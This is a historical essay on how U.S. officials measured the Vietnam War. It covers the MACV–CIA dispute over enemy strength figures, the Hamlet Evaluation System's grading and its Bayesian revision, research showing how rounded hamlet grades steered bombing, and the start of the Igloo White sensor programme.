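SNIE 14.3-67, whose infiltration table made recent months look so quiet, appeared on November 13, 1967. A library catalogue lists its declassified text as CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). In it, the agencies acknowledged fairly candidly that earlier estimates had been too low for every category except regular forces, and that the new figures reflected better information rather than real growth. They could not confidently estimate the militia's current size, but they mentioned documents suggesting about 150,000 in early 1966 and said it had suffered heavy losses since.

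A busy official was more likely to read the conclusions at the front, which gave 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, or 208,000 at most. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* calls this the final order of battle, but the total leaves out support troops. The previous year's estimate, which used broader categories, had given 285,000 to 305,000. Anyone who compared the two numbers would have concluded that the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 men.

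MACV's monthly summary for September 1967 listed total enemy strength as 295,840. In October MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but stopped counting the militia and political cadres, and the total fell to 235,852. Publicly, MACV reported a fall from 285,000 to 242,000. A senior CIA officer who saw the draft announcement compared it to a Potemkin village. On November 21 Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy could see his own strength "steadily declining".

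### Was MACV right to leave out the militia?

MACV had respectable reasons for leaving the self-defence militia out of its count. They were part-time villagers of very uneven quality, and nobody had good information on how many there were. A total that counts one of them the same as a North Vietnamese infantryman is little help in predicting the next battle. Walsh accepts that MACV's narrower list was a reasonable definition of the combat threat. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, thought it would have been dishonest to insist on the higher figure when the evidence for it was "spongy".

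These are good arguments for reporting the militia separately, with a wide range, but weaker ones for giving no figure, since MACV had been publishing an exact one for over a year. They also came up just when an honest estimate would have exceeded the ceiling. The militia did fight, and Carver protested after the conference that the Viet Cong often gave irregulars combat tasks.

The exclusion also caused an error in the attrition arithmetic. After Tet, MACV subtracted all the enemy dead it reported from the categories it still counted, although some of the dead must have been militiamen. If 300 of 1,000 reported dead were militiamen, MACV's total would fall by 1,000 even though the forces it counted had lost only 700. The CIA memorandum argued that MACV should spread the losses across all the groups that suffered them.

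### The surprise of January 1968

At the end of January 1968, during the lunar new year holiday of Tet, communist forces launched surprise attacks on 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in two days, as well as on Saigon. The estimate of enemy strength had left out militia, but its larger error was in the category on which both sides of the dispute over the count had agreed.

MACV's order of battle for January 31 showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. Within a month its analysts had raised that to 77,800, and by July they put the January strength at 93,501, which meant the original figure had missed two soldiers in five. For regular forces as a whole, including the Viet Cong's, CIA's *The Probable Strength of the Viet Cong Main and Local and North* (1968) concludes that the true number was probably well above 160,000, compared with about 115,000 in the order of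 battle. The CIA used MACV's definition, so the gap did not come from a disagreement about who counts as a soldier. Carver's memorandum attributes 22,000 of the missing men to units that had arrived since November, too recently to be counted under a method that required strict proof. *The War in Numbers* finds that within months of August 1967, analysts were under pressure to hold down even the figures for North Vietnamese regulars, and suggests that an honest count might have led people to take warnings more seriously.

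On December 8 a small group at the CIA's Saigon station, led by Bob Layton, warned, based on captured documents and interrogations, of an all-out offensive that would probably decide the future direction of the war. Carver passed the paper to the White House with a note that it did not represent the agency's considered view. Analysts at CIA headquarters had just concluded in a study that the enemy saw no need to change strategy.

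The low count does not easily explain the surprise. Most of the CIA's Vietnam analysts still believed the enemy was far more numerous than MACV acknowledged, yet CIA headquarters missed the offensive. Layton anticipated it without relying on a high count. He thought the enemy might strike because attrition would soon make such an attack impossible.

The actions of General Weyand, who by then commanded the troops around Saigon, are evidence on the other side. He was alarmed by enemy radio traffic and because he believed MACV was greatly underestimating the local Viet Cong. He persuaded Westmoreland to move battalions back towards the capital, and Ford thinks that this and other last-minute precautions saved the city from disaster.

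The intelligence agencies' own review blamed the surprise on several things, including a lack of spies high in the communist leadership, the enemy's secrecy, and a widespread belief that nobody would attack during the holiday. But it also found that estimates of attrition, infiltration and recruitment had "degraded our image of the enemy". The figures probably weren't the only cause, but they made it easier to dismiss captured plans for a general offensive as propaganda, since an army believed to be in decline seemed unable to carry them out.

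Some have drawn the opposite lesson from Tet. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the Saigon figures had been about right. According to the historian Edwin Moïse, the political scientist James Wirtz suggested that MACV's estimates of combat forces may even have been too high. Moïse, who also wrote *The War in Numbers* and admits he is hardly unbiased, calls the idea preposterous. The fighting after Tet supports him. It killed an average of 403 Americans a week for 21 consecutive weeks, which is hard to explain if the enemy was weaker than MACV thought.

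### What came out in court

In January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy: A Vietnam Deception*, a documentary based on Adams's charges. Westmoreland sued the network, several of its employees and Adams for libel. The trial ran from late 1984 to early 1985 and ended without a verdict, but it put many secret documents and sworn statements on the record.

McChristian and Hawkins both testified that the ceiling of 300,000 had been political and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Their testimony is stronger than most testimony given years later, because both men were admitting to failures in their own command and the cables of 1967 support them. Davidson testified for Westmoreland. Colonel Daniel Graham had defended the ceiling at the Saigon conference, but according to Allen, who is the only source for this, Graham told him privately that "of course" he never believed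 it.

Moïse judges that the programme proved the distortion but was wrong to suggest that it had left President Johnson uninformed. The record supports him on the militia. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had warned Johnson that the press might seize on the "previous underestimate". In October 1967 the American ambassador in Saigon cabled the White House that a leak of the higher figures would be "devastating". These men knew about the problem with the total and worried about how the public would react.

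Johnson may have known less about the North Vietnamese regulars. MACV quietly raised its January figure from 55,744 to 77,800, and the report does not seem to have reached the White House. The public first learned of the dispute on March 19, 1968, seven weeks after the offensive began, from a New York Times report by Neil Sheehan, to whom Daniel Ellsberg had passed secret documents.

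## How the Hamlet Evaluation System turned reports into security grades

Officials used the order of battle to show that the enemy was shrinking and the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to show that the government was gaining ground. The American mission in Saigon had started the HES at McNamara's request. Every month it produced a single figure for Washington, the percentage of South Vietnam's people who lived in places graded C or better. Officials called these people "relatively secure".

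### Eighteen letters for each hamlet

A hamlet is a cluster of houses, and several hamlets make up a village. Each month, the senior American adviser in each district filled in a worksheet for every hamlet that the Viet Cong did not control. He graded the hamlet from A (best) to E on each of 18 indicators. Nine indicators covered security, including guerrilla units in the village, recent attacks and the hamlet's own defences. The other nine covered development, such as schools, medical care and public works.

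Advisers chose each letter grade from printed descriptions, and Pool and colleagues reproduce the ones for education. A hamlet got an E if it had no government schooling, and a D if it had part-time lessons but no permanent classroom in use. It got a C if it had government classrooms but at least 25 percent of its children were not enrolled, and a B if at least 90 percent were enrolled. For an A, at least 90 percent had to attend, and the hamlet also needed adult literacy classes and access to secondary or vocational schooling. A hamlet that enrolled 80 percent of its children therefore fitted neither B nor C. Under the guidelines, advisers had to pick the closest description, but they complained of such gaps, especially in the development half of the worksheet.

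Other instructions produced odd results. A hamlet got an A in any field where the government did nothing because nobody needed anything. A good Catholic school counted for little, because the descriptions covered only government-sponsored schools. Many advisers also relied on the worksheet and skipped the longer guidelines. For medical care, the worksheet mentioned only visits by travelling teams, so some advisers gave an E to hamlets a short ride from a good government clinic. A separate list of problem areas covered Viet Cong taxes, corrupt officials and misconduct by friendly troops, but the answers did not count toward the average.

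In an invented example, a hamlet of 3,000 people has weak defences and guerrillas often come through at night, but it also has a decent school, a clinic and a new bridge. A grade of A is worth 5 points and an E is worth 1.

| Group of indicators | Adviser's letters | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy military activity | D, C, D | 7 |
| Enemy political activity | D, D, D | 6 |
| Hamlet defence | C, D, C | 8 |
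| Government administration | C, B, C | 10 |
| Health, education and welfare | B, B, C | 11 |
| Economic development | B, C, B | 11 |

The hamlet's security indicators average 2.33, a D, and its development indicators average 3.56, a B. All 18 together total 53 points and average 2.94, so the hamlet gets a C, with high scores for the school and the bridge offsetting low scores for guerrilla activity.

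Officers at the province reviewed the worksheets. The computer in Saigon then converted the letters to numbers, averaged them and added up the population in each grade. All 3,000 inhabitants of the invented hamlet would have counted as relatively secure, and anyone who saw only the national percentage would not have known about the D for security. A single letter could also change a hamlet's overall grade. With 44 points a hamlet averages 2.44, which rounds to a D, and with 45 it averages 2.50, which rounds to a C. An adviser who rated public works one letter higher could therefore add 3,000 people to the number counted as relatively secure.

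### What the advisers knew

Pool and colleagues examined the grades for the Army as employees of the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company. They began fieldwork in August 1967 and delivered their report on May 1, 1968. Three teams, each with a Special Forces officer and a civilian analyst, visited 18 provinces. The teams questioned the advisers in 40 districts, about 18 percent of the districts with advisers, and promised them anonymity.

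Some advisers knew their hamlets well. Of the 39 advisers with figures on visits, 16 visited at least 80 percent of their hamlets in a month, but 13 visited fewer than 60 percent. The 11 advisers who thought their district dangerous travelled least, and 7 of them were in the group with the fewest visits. Thirty of the 40 advisers named the Vietnamese district chief as a source, although the grades reflected on his work. Twenty-two had no training in Vietnamese.

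Advisers spent between 45 minutes and 40 hours a month filling in the forms, with an average of 12.3 hours. Twenty-eight advisers had difficulty fitting what they saw to the indicators. One indicator depended on how long outside enemy forces would need to reach the hamlet, and advisers did not know whether to assume the enemy would come on foot or by motorized sampan. Advisers could enter a "confidence level" to show doubt, but 22 of the 40 thought this had little value because the categories were ambiguous, and another five saw no value in it.

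### Asking the villagers

To see whether other people would have graded the hamlets the same way, teams of Saigon university students interviewed 543 inhabitants and 66 hamlet officials. They worked in 106 hamlets in 28 of the 40 districts, and kept apart from the American teams so that local people would not connect the two. Analysts turned the interviews into letter grades, using the indicators that interviewees could know something about. This gave each hamlet one rating from its inhabitants and, where possible, one from its chief. The analysts added their own rating, which had to lie within the range of the others.

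The table shows how closely each set of ratings followed the advisers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

| Compared with the advisers | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

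Pool and colleagues called the security ratings highly reliable and judged the system "basically sound" for districts and for the country as a whole, though they would not rely on single indicators in single hamlets. Their verdict on security looks generous, since a correlation of 0.53 means the advisers' ratings account for only about 28 percent of the variation in the analysts'. They replied, fairly, that their own comparison ratings were rough and that random errors in either set of ratings lower a correlation. The students also could not safely enter any hamlet rated E or controlled by the Viet Cong, so the sample lacked the worst places, on which all the raters might well have agreed.

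The agreement with the chiefs may also have been inflated, because 18 of the 40 advisers used village and hamlet chiefs as sources. The inhabitants were a more independent check. The adviser's grade was within one letter of theirs in 68.9 percent of the hamlets, only slightly above the 66.8 percent that Pool and colleagues calculated would occur by chance. Agreement may have been low because the inhabitants knew little about some of the subjects or were wary of strangers with a questionnaire.

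If the advisers, chiefs and analysts had all missed a secret Viet Cong committee in a hamlet, their shared mistake would have counted as a success in this test of reliability.

### Optimism without inflation

The Simulmatics team also looked for deliberate inflation and found no evidence of it. Only one adviser in 40 said his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Two reported that a district chief had tried and failed to influence them. Officers at the province denied judging advisers by their hamlets' progress, and the grades did not climb steadily during an adviser's tour.

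Yet the advisers' overall ratings were higher than everyone else's. In about 31 of the 106 hamlets, the adviser's rating was more than one letter above the inhabitants', and in about two it was more than one letter below. The gap came from the development ratings. On security, the advisers were no more optimistic than the others, and perhaps slightly less so. These findings don't show that the advisers deliberately inflated their ratings, because an officer can be honestly too hopeful about schools and clinics. The average grade was within one letter of the analysts' in all nine districts that had a civilian adviser, but more than one letter higher in seven of the other 19. The samples are small, but they suggest that soldiers had more trouble judging civilian matters.

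The advisers' optimism was also greatest in the largest hamlets, where it would most affect the national percentage. They graded 11 of the 27 hamlets with over 2,500 people more than one letter higher than the analysts did, but only five of the 24 with under 1,000.

Pool and colleagues still trusted the trend, but the bias may not have been constant. Half of the advisers changed some of their predecessors' ratings in their first month. In June 1967, after MACV had revised the system, between 68 and 91 percent of advisers made changes, and the revision may well have been the reason. A reader of the national total could not tell these changes from changes in the hamlets themselves. The Simulmatics team proposed that advisers put an asterisk next to any grade they changed only because they had come to see the hamlet differently.

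One of later critics' main complaints about the system is that it created pressure to show progress. The Simulmatics finding does not refute them, because in 1967 the advisers' immediate superiors paid little attention to the grades. Only four of the 18 provinces put definite emphasis on the report, and at most regional headquarters a major or captain read it, mainly to prepare briefings. Pool and colleagues warned that if superiors began to stress the report, advisers might take this as a call for progress. The 1967 incentives are therefore weak evidence about later years, when more people were watching the percentage.

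### The percentage before and after Tet

At the end of 1967, the system put about 67 percent of the population in the relatively secure grades. After the Tet attacks, the figure fell to about 60 percent, so more than a million of the country's roughly 17 million people had lost their secure status.

The system did register bad news. Advisers lowered their grades, which suggests they were not only trying to please. But the figure from before the offensive had given no warning, and the design of the worksheet helps to explain why. It described conditions hamlet by hamlet, while the enemy was preparing to attack towns and cities. Troops on their way to a provincial capital could pass a hamlet without attacking it, and they would show up mainly in the indicator for outside forces. If an adviser discovered a regiment nearby and cut that indicator's grade from B to E, the hamlet's average would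 fall by 3 points divided by 18, or 0.17, usually too little to change its overall grade.

The worksheet also had nowhere to record whom the inhabitants supported, as several advisers told the Simulmatics teams in 1967. A family could send its children to a government school, use the government clinic and still say nothing about the soldiers who came through at night. Another indicator might not have solved this, because an adviser who spoke no Vietnamese and rarely visited the hamlet would probably have had to guess the letter grade for loyalty.

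### Two kinds of information

RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* examines how the items varied with one another, rather than how the grades compared with other people's opinions. Two underlying factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the common variance, which is the variation that the items share. A hamlet that scored well on one security item therefore tended to score well on the others, and the same was true of the development items.

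This is a good argument against a single average, because a D for security and a B for development would have given a reader more information than the invented hamlet's 2.94. But the result does not prove that real hamlets differed in just these two ways. An adviser would have produced the same pattern by forming one general impression of how safe a hamlet was and another of how well it was doing, then choosing letters to match.

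### The 1970 revision

In the version that came into use in 1970, advisers answered factual questions instead of choosing the grades themselves. They answered some questions monthly and others quarterly, entering the number of a printed answer each time. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that a Bayesian algorithm then combined the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 to 5. The set of questions could change, because the designers wanted to add and drop questions without rewriting the programs. The files described in the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) Basic Master File, 1969* contain 187 question records, in a version dated January 1973.

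The adviser kept a card for each hamlet during the month, and at the end he copied his answers onto a form in English and Vietnamese. The senior adviser for the province could add comments but not change the answers. The forms reached Saigon around the 5th of the next month, and the printed reports were ready about ten days later. Before typists entered the answers on punch cards, reviewers spent a total of 12 working days checking the forms for the whole country. If there were still about 11,000 hamlets, the reviewers had about half a minute for each, enough to notice a blank or an illegible number but not to find out whether an answer was true.

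The quarterly part of the form arrived with the previous answers already printed on it, and the adviser wrote in only the changes. This must have saved a lot of work, but it also meant that an answer nobody had checked for a year looked the same as one checked last week.

### How Bayes's rule produced a score

Bayes's rule is a method for revising an opinion when new evidence arrives. *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence* (Blunt, Luckie and colleagues, 1967), a report for the Navy, had already proposed it as an aid for analysts who had to combine many incomplete and doubtful reports.

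In a hamlet's case, the calculation starts with a probability for each of the five grades. It multiplies each one by the chance that a hamlet with that grade would give the reported answer. It then divides by the total, so that the five probabilities again add up to 1:

P(grade | answer) = P(answer | grade) × P(grade) ÷ (the sum of these products for all five grades)

Here P(grade | answer) is the probability of a grade once the answer is known, and P(answer | grade) is the probability of the answer in a hamlet with that grade. The HES computer file has 666 records, one for each answer that the calculation used. Each record contains five values of P(answer | grade), one for each grade, which makes 3,330 probabilities in total.

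The numbers in this example are invented. An adviser reports that insurgents entered a hamlet once during the month and that the hamlet chief sleeps there every night. Before the system processes these answers, all the grades are equally likely.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "entered once" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
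| Probability after the first answer | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Chance of "chief sleeps there" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability after both answers | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

For grade A, the first step is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The products for all five grades sum to 0.25, and 0.01 divided by 0.25 is 0.04. The incursion makes C and D the most likely grades, and the chief's habit then moves some probability from D to B. A natural score is the sum of each grade's points times its final probability, which is 3.3.

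The Hamlet Evaluation System's computer rounded each hamlet's score to a whole number before printing it, so scores from 2.50 to 3.49 counted as a C and those from 3.50 to 4.49 as a B. Hamlets scoring 3.49 and 3.50 therefore appeared a full grade apart, while hamlets scoring 2.50 and 3.49 received the same grade.

The algorithm applied Bayes's rule to 19 narrow topics, such as enemy military presence or public health, then combined the results into broader ratings. In the 1971 revision, the final grade was generally the same as the security rating, and the development rating could change it only when it was appreciably higher or lower than the security rating. A new school was therefore less likely than in 1967 to offset the presence of guerrillas in a hamlet's grade. If the answer to one particular question indicated Viet Cong control, the hamlet went into a separate category and received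 no score, regardless of the other answers.

Unlike the 1967 average, the system could leave a topic unrated. This happened when the adviser had answered too few of the questions, or when the answers left the five probabilities too close to 0.20 each. To test for closeness, the computer squared each probability's distance from 0.20, added the squares and compared the sum with a minimum of 0.03. The sum after the first answer in the example is 0.058, so one informative answer could be enough to pass this second test.

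### Where the judgement went

The weak point was the stored probabilities. To measure them properly, someone would have had to take a large number of hamlets known to deserve a B and count how often the chief slept at home. Pool and colleagues had explained that nobody had an independent standard for identifying such hamlets. The probabilities must therefore have depended heavily on the opinions of the people who set them. Blunt and colleagues had listed the difficulty of deriving numerical values among the main obstacles to using Bayes's rule in intelligence work.

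They also listed dependence between pieces of data. The rule in its simplest form treats every answer as independent evidence. Suppose the form in the example also asks whether the chief is available after dark, and the adviser says yes because he knows the chief sleeps there. If the second question has the same probabilities as the first, the score rises from 3.3 to 3.7 and the hamlet moves from C to B, even though the adviser has only reported the same fact twice. Some overlap was hard to avoid with 169 questions about a small place.

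The revision still made it harder for an adviser to give a hamlet a better grade just because he felt hopeful about it. It also made hamlets easier to compare, because the computer applied the same probabilities everywhere. But it didn't help an adviser report on a hamlet he hadn't visited. He could enter "unknown", or he could ask the district chief, as many advisers had in 1967.

Later scholars have found the answers useful despite these faults. Dell and Querubin compare hamlets just above and just below the rounding thresholds to study the effects of bombing, which commanders allocated partly by these grades. If advisers were equally too hopeful about both groups, the difference between the groups would still be correct. Dell and Querubin also found similar patterns in opinion surveys and in the armed forces' own records, so errors peculiar to the HES are unlikely to explain their results.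 But an official who wanted to tell the public that two-thirds of the country was secure needed the level itself to be right, and a bias shared by all the advisers would have distorted his percentage.

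## What happened when hamlet grades guided bombing

From 1970, officers planning air strikes in South Vietnam could look up a hamlet's printed grade when choosing targets. They saw only the rounded grade. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the rounding cutoffs to find out how the bombing affected nearby villages.

### How a letter reached the bombing plan

More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of these in advance, within a fixed quota of flights. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning a flight, but as the air war grew, the military shortened the procedure so they could assign many more. Hamlet grades suited this kind of planning because each summed up a hamlet in a single letter.

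An Air Force history from 1969 lists hamlet security among the things planners considered, along with the region's goals, the safety and position of friendly troops, and enemy movements. Much about targeting is still secret, and the history was written before the new grades circulated, so the best evidence that planners used them is the pattern of strikes. In an article for general readers, Dell and Querubin wrote that the United States used the hamlets' grades "to decide which ones to bomb", a stronger claim than their paper makes.

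Two arguments supported bombing near insecure hamlets. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser until 1966, argued that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by increasing the harm to those responsible for it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that mass migration from the countryside to the cities would deprive a rural revolution of its strength. If they were right, Viet Cong activity should have fallen after strikes.

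### Two hamlets and a rounding rule

Suppose a hamlet's grade depends on only two topics, local government and enemy military presence. Two hamlets both score 4.2 for local government, which rounds to 4. On enemy presence, one scores 3.51 and the other 3.49 because their advisers answered a few questions slightly differently. The computer rounds these to 4 and 3. It then averages each hamlet's two rounded scores and rounds down, so the first hamlet gets a 4, or B, and the second a 3, or C. The real system combined more topics, but a tiny difference in one of them could still change the final grade.

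The computer never output the exact scores, so Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct them. The advisers' answers had survived on tapes because they were subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM. The probabilities for the calculation were in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington. According to these papers, officers in the field had supplied the probabilities for one topic by filling in a survey about the design of "a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied widely, and the designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Different officers would have produced different probabilities, which would have put some hamlets on the other side of a cutoff. This arbitrariness was a flaw in the system, but it helped the study because hamlets just above and just below a cutoff should have differed in little except their grade.

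### Using the cutoff as an instrument

A direct comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading, because the military struck places where the insurgents were already strong. To get around such problems, economists look for an instrument, something that changes how much bombing a place receives but affects the outcome in no other way. Dell and Querubin's instrument was whether a hamlet fell just below a cutoff. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

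effect of strikes = (difference in outcome across the cutoff) ÷ (difference in strikes across the cutoff)

The comparison included about 12,200 hamlets, each counted once, in the first quarter when its score came close to a cutoff. The calculation controlled for the date, the nearest cutoff and the answers that went into the score. A month counted as having a strike if the adviser reported friendly air or artillery fire in or near a populated part of the village.

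In the quarter after grading, hamlets just below a cutoff had strikes in 5.4 percentage points more months than hamlets just above it. The average was 28 percent of months. The gap varied by cutoff, as these approximate monthly chances of a strike show:

| Cutoff | Just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 5% | 10% |
| B–C | 25% | 30% |
| C–D | 50% | 50% |
| D–E | 55% | nearly 75% |

The invented hamlets scoring 3.51 and 3.49 would have fallen on opposite sides of the line between B and C. Two hamlets scoring 2.51 and 2.49, a C and a D, would have been about equally likely to be bombed.

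The pilot in the second half of 1969 provided a placebo test, because the computer was already calculating the new scores but nobody was circulating them. If something other than the printed grade had changed at the cutoffs, the gap in strikes should have appeared then too. Instead, hamlets just below a cutoff had fewer strikes in the next quarter, by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The margin allows for a gap of up to about 2 points in the other direction, but not one of 5.4. Strikes before grading were also similar on both sides of the cutoffs, as were Viet Cong attacks on troops going back to 1964.

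The instrument would be invalid if a lower grade affected a hamlet other than through bombing. Dell and Querubin looked for sudden changes at the cutoffs in ground operations, naval attacks, local militia and development teams in the following quarter, and found none. An effect on the advisers is harder to rule out, because printed grades went back to the provinces and an adviser who saw a C may have answered the next form more pessimistically. Opinion surveys offer some reassurance because Vietnamese interviewers collected them separately. People in hamlets just below the cutoffs reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police, though the surveys covered far fewer hamlets.

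### What the bombing did

The table compares a hamlet with no strikes to one with the average, which was strikes in about 26 percent of the months from grading until the American withdrawal.

| Outcome | Sample mean | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political cadres | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
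| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic organizations | 29% | −13 |

These changes are larger than any observed at the cutoffs. Over the whole period, falling just below a cutoff increased the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points, which implies a difference of about 4.5 points in the presence of guerrilla squads. The 27-point figure comes from multiplying that difference by six, on the assumption that every additional month of strikes does the same damage. It is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 49 points, and the interval for attacks includes zero. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size because most measures of security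 and government moved the same way, though health care did not clearly change.

The results do not support the case for bombing. Viet Cong activity rose. Dell and Querubin also found no clear effect on hamlet population, so the strikes do not seem to have caused the mass migration that Huntington had in mind. Guerrillas had not simply moved in from elsewhere, since village squads consisted of local people and security in neighbouring areas changed little or got slightly worse.

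Inaccurate bombing may explain much of this. Half of all bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target, so a bomb aimed near a village could easily hit a house. Dell and Querubin report that in interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, grievances against the government were a strong motive for joining, particularly when an attack had killed a civilian relative. The economic damage seems to have been smaller and slower, although the data on it are poor.

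### The loop between score and bombs

The invented hamlet at 3.49 gets a C and is bombed somewhat more than its neighbour over the next three months. Some villagers join the guerrillas, and the adviser reports a new squad. The next score falls to 3.2, which is still a C but further from the cutoff. Planners read the new printout and send more aircraft. If the score keeps falling, the grade drops to a D, and the hamlet's monthly chance of a strike rises to about one in two.

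Dell and Querubin found evidence for each step. A lower grade led to more strikes in the next quarter. In that same quarter, going from no strikes to the average level lowered a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points (the sample mean was 65 percent). The next score then reflected this worse security. The gap in strikes between hamlets rounded down and those rounded up was 5.4 percentage points in the first quarter and averaged 4.4 points over the period until the Americans left, even though the computer calculated a new score after the first quarter.

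A planner would have had trouble noticing any of this. The grade had marked the hamlet as insecure, and later reports confirmed it. To discover that the bombing had helped make it insecure, he would have needed to compare it with the hamlet at 3.51, but his printout did not show which hamlets had been close to a cutoff. More honest reporting would not have helped either, because the loop was strongest when advisers recorded the damage accurately and their reports lowered the score.

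The bombing policy was at least as much to blame as the score. If bombing had driven the guerrillas out, the same procedure would have raised the next score and reduced the bombing. If planners had seen the scores to two decimal places, they would have treated the two hamlets alike, but they might have bombed both. The study is therefore stronger evidence against bombing near villages than against grading them.

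### How far the result reaches

The estimates apply only to hamlets where the grade changed the decision about whether to bomb. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have struck it whatever the hamlet's grade, and those strikes may have worked better. About 81 percent of the observations were near the A–B and B–C cutoffs, so the estimates are much less informative about D and E hamlets, where strikes were most common. They don't cover hamlets under Viet Cong control, which received no score.

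Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The Marines commanded the northern side and put small units into villages to work with local forces. The Army commanded the southern side and relied more on heavy firepower. Within 25 kilometres of the boundary, armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present on the Marines' side, although their political cadres were about as active on both sides. The results were similar for 1969 alone, before the new grades could have influenced targeting, which suggests that firepower did harm even when the grades did not guide it. But this comparison covers only 302 hamlets in 64 villages, and the two services differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers.

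### An earlier test of the bombing

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas had already concluded in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011) that bombing strengthened the Viet Cong. They used data from July to December 1969, when the new scores were not in circulation, so they could test whether bombing reduced security but not whether low grades attracted bombs. Their bombing data came from pilots' debriefings, so it did not depend on the advisers who rated the hamlets.

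For more than 10,000 hamlets, researchers counted the bombing missions within two kilometres in September and compared control of the hamlet in July and December. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control in July, 50 percent of the unbombed and 39 percent of the bombed had become contested or government-controlled by December. Among those fully under insurgent control in July, 51 percent of the unbombed and 74 percent of the bombed were still fully under insurgent control in December.

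Those comparisons cannot rule out that aircraft bombed hamlets where the government was already losing control. Kocher and colleagues therefore used hamlets' July and August control ratings as instruments for bombing in September, while holding the September rating constant. This works only if the earlier ratings have no other connection with control in December. Dell and Querubin considered that unlikely, with good reason. If an adviser misjudged a hamlet in September, his July and August ratings would still contain information about its true condition, and would help to predict December's rating even if no bombs fell. The two earlier ratings passed a statistical test of their validity as instruments, but they probably shared this flaw, and such a test can easily miss a flaw that both instruments share.

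One result also suggests that something went wrong, because the method estimated that any bombing at all moved a hamlet 9.2 points towards insurgent control on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. A second method, which paired bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, gave more believable results. It estimated that bombing made a hamlet under full insurgent control about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way. However, this method could not account for unrecorded differences between hamlets, and Kocher and colleagues worried most about ground troop activity. Dell and Querubin's cutoffs provide better evidence of cause and effect, and the earlier study adds an independent record of where the bombs fell.

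Heavy fire on civilian areas may not backfire in every war. A 2009 study by Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell after Russian forces shelled villages in Chechnya more or less at random. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen rebels may have been easier for their own communities to influence than the Viet Cong, who had a party hierarchy and outside support. They also point out that Lyall counted attacks, and that insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack it.

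## Igloo White: sensors, computers and truck kills

The grades that guided bombing in South Vietnam came from advisers who worked in the districts they reported on. In southern Laos, the Americans had very few people on the ground, and they wanted to know how many trucks were driving south at night. North Vietnam sent soldiers and supplies through this region on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network that may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, much of it under jungle. From December 1967, American aircraft dropped microphones and vibration detectors along the roads, and a computer centre in Thailand used their signals to locate the trucks. The programme changed its name several times and is best known as Igloo White.

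McNamara started the program in September 1966, after losing faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. A group of university scientists had told him that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South, and had proposed a barrier of mines and sensors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs and all the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the idea. The Pentagon abandoned the part of the barrier that was to cross Vietnam but kept the part in Laos.

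### A convoy in March 1968

*Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968), an Air Force report on the first season, describes how an officer at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand could identify a convoy as five trucks moving north at 17 kilometres an hour, although nobody had seen them.

The trucks had passed a string of four to eight sensors beside a road. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations, while acoustic ones hung from trees by their parachutes and transmitted sound. Each sensor had its own radio code, so anyone receiving a signal knew where it came from. The signals were too weak to reach Thailand, so EC-121s, military versions of an airliner, circled overhead in eight-hour shifts to relay them.

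At Nakhon Phanom, a computer turned the signals into tables. Every five minutes a messenger brought an officer, usually a lieutenant, a new printout that covered 50 minutes and showed the percentage of each minute that each sensor had been active. The officer looked for activity that moved from sensor to sensor along a string. He then calculated the convoy's speed by dividing the distance between two sensors by the time between their first activations. If they were 850 metres apart and the second came on three minutes after the first, the convoy was moving at 17 kilometres an hour.

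He estimated the number of trucks from how long each sensor stayed active. At that speed, a column that takes 90 seconds to pass is 425 metres long. It would contain about five trucks if the drivers kept 100 metres apart, or nine at 50 metres.

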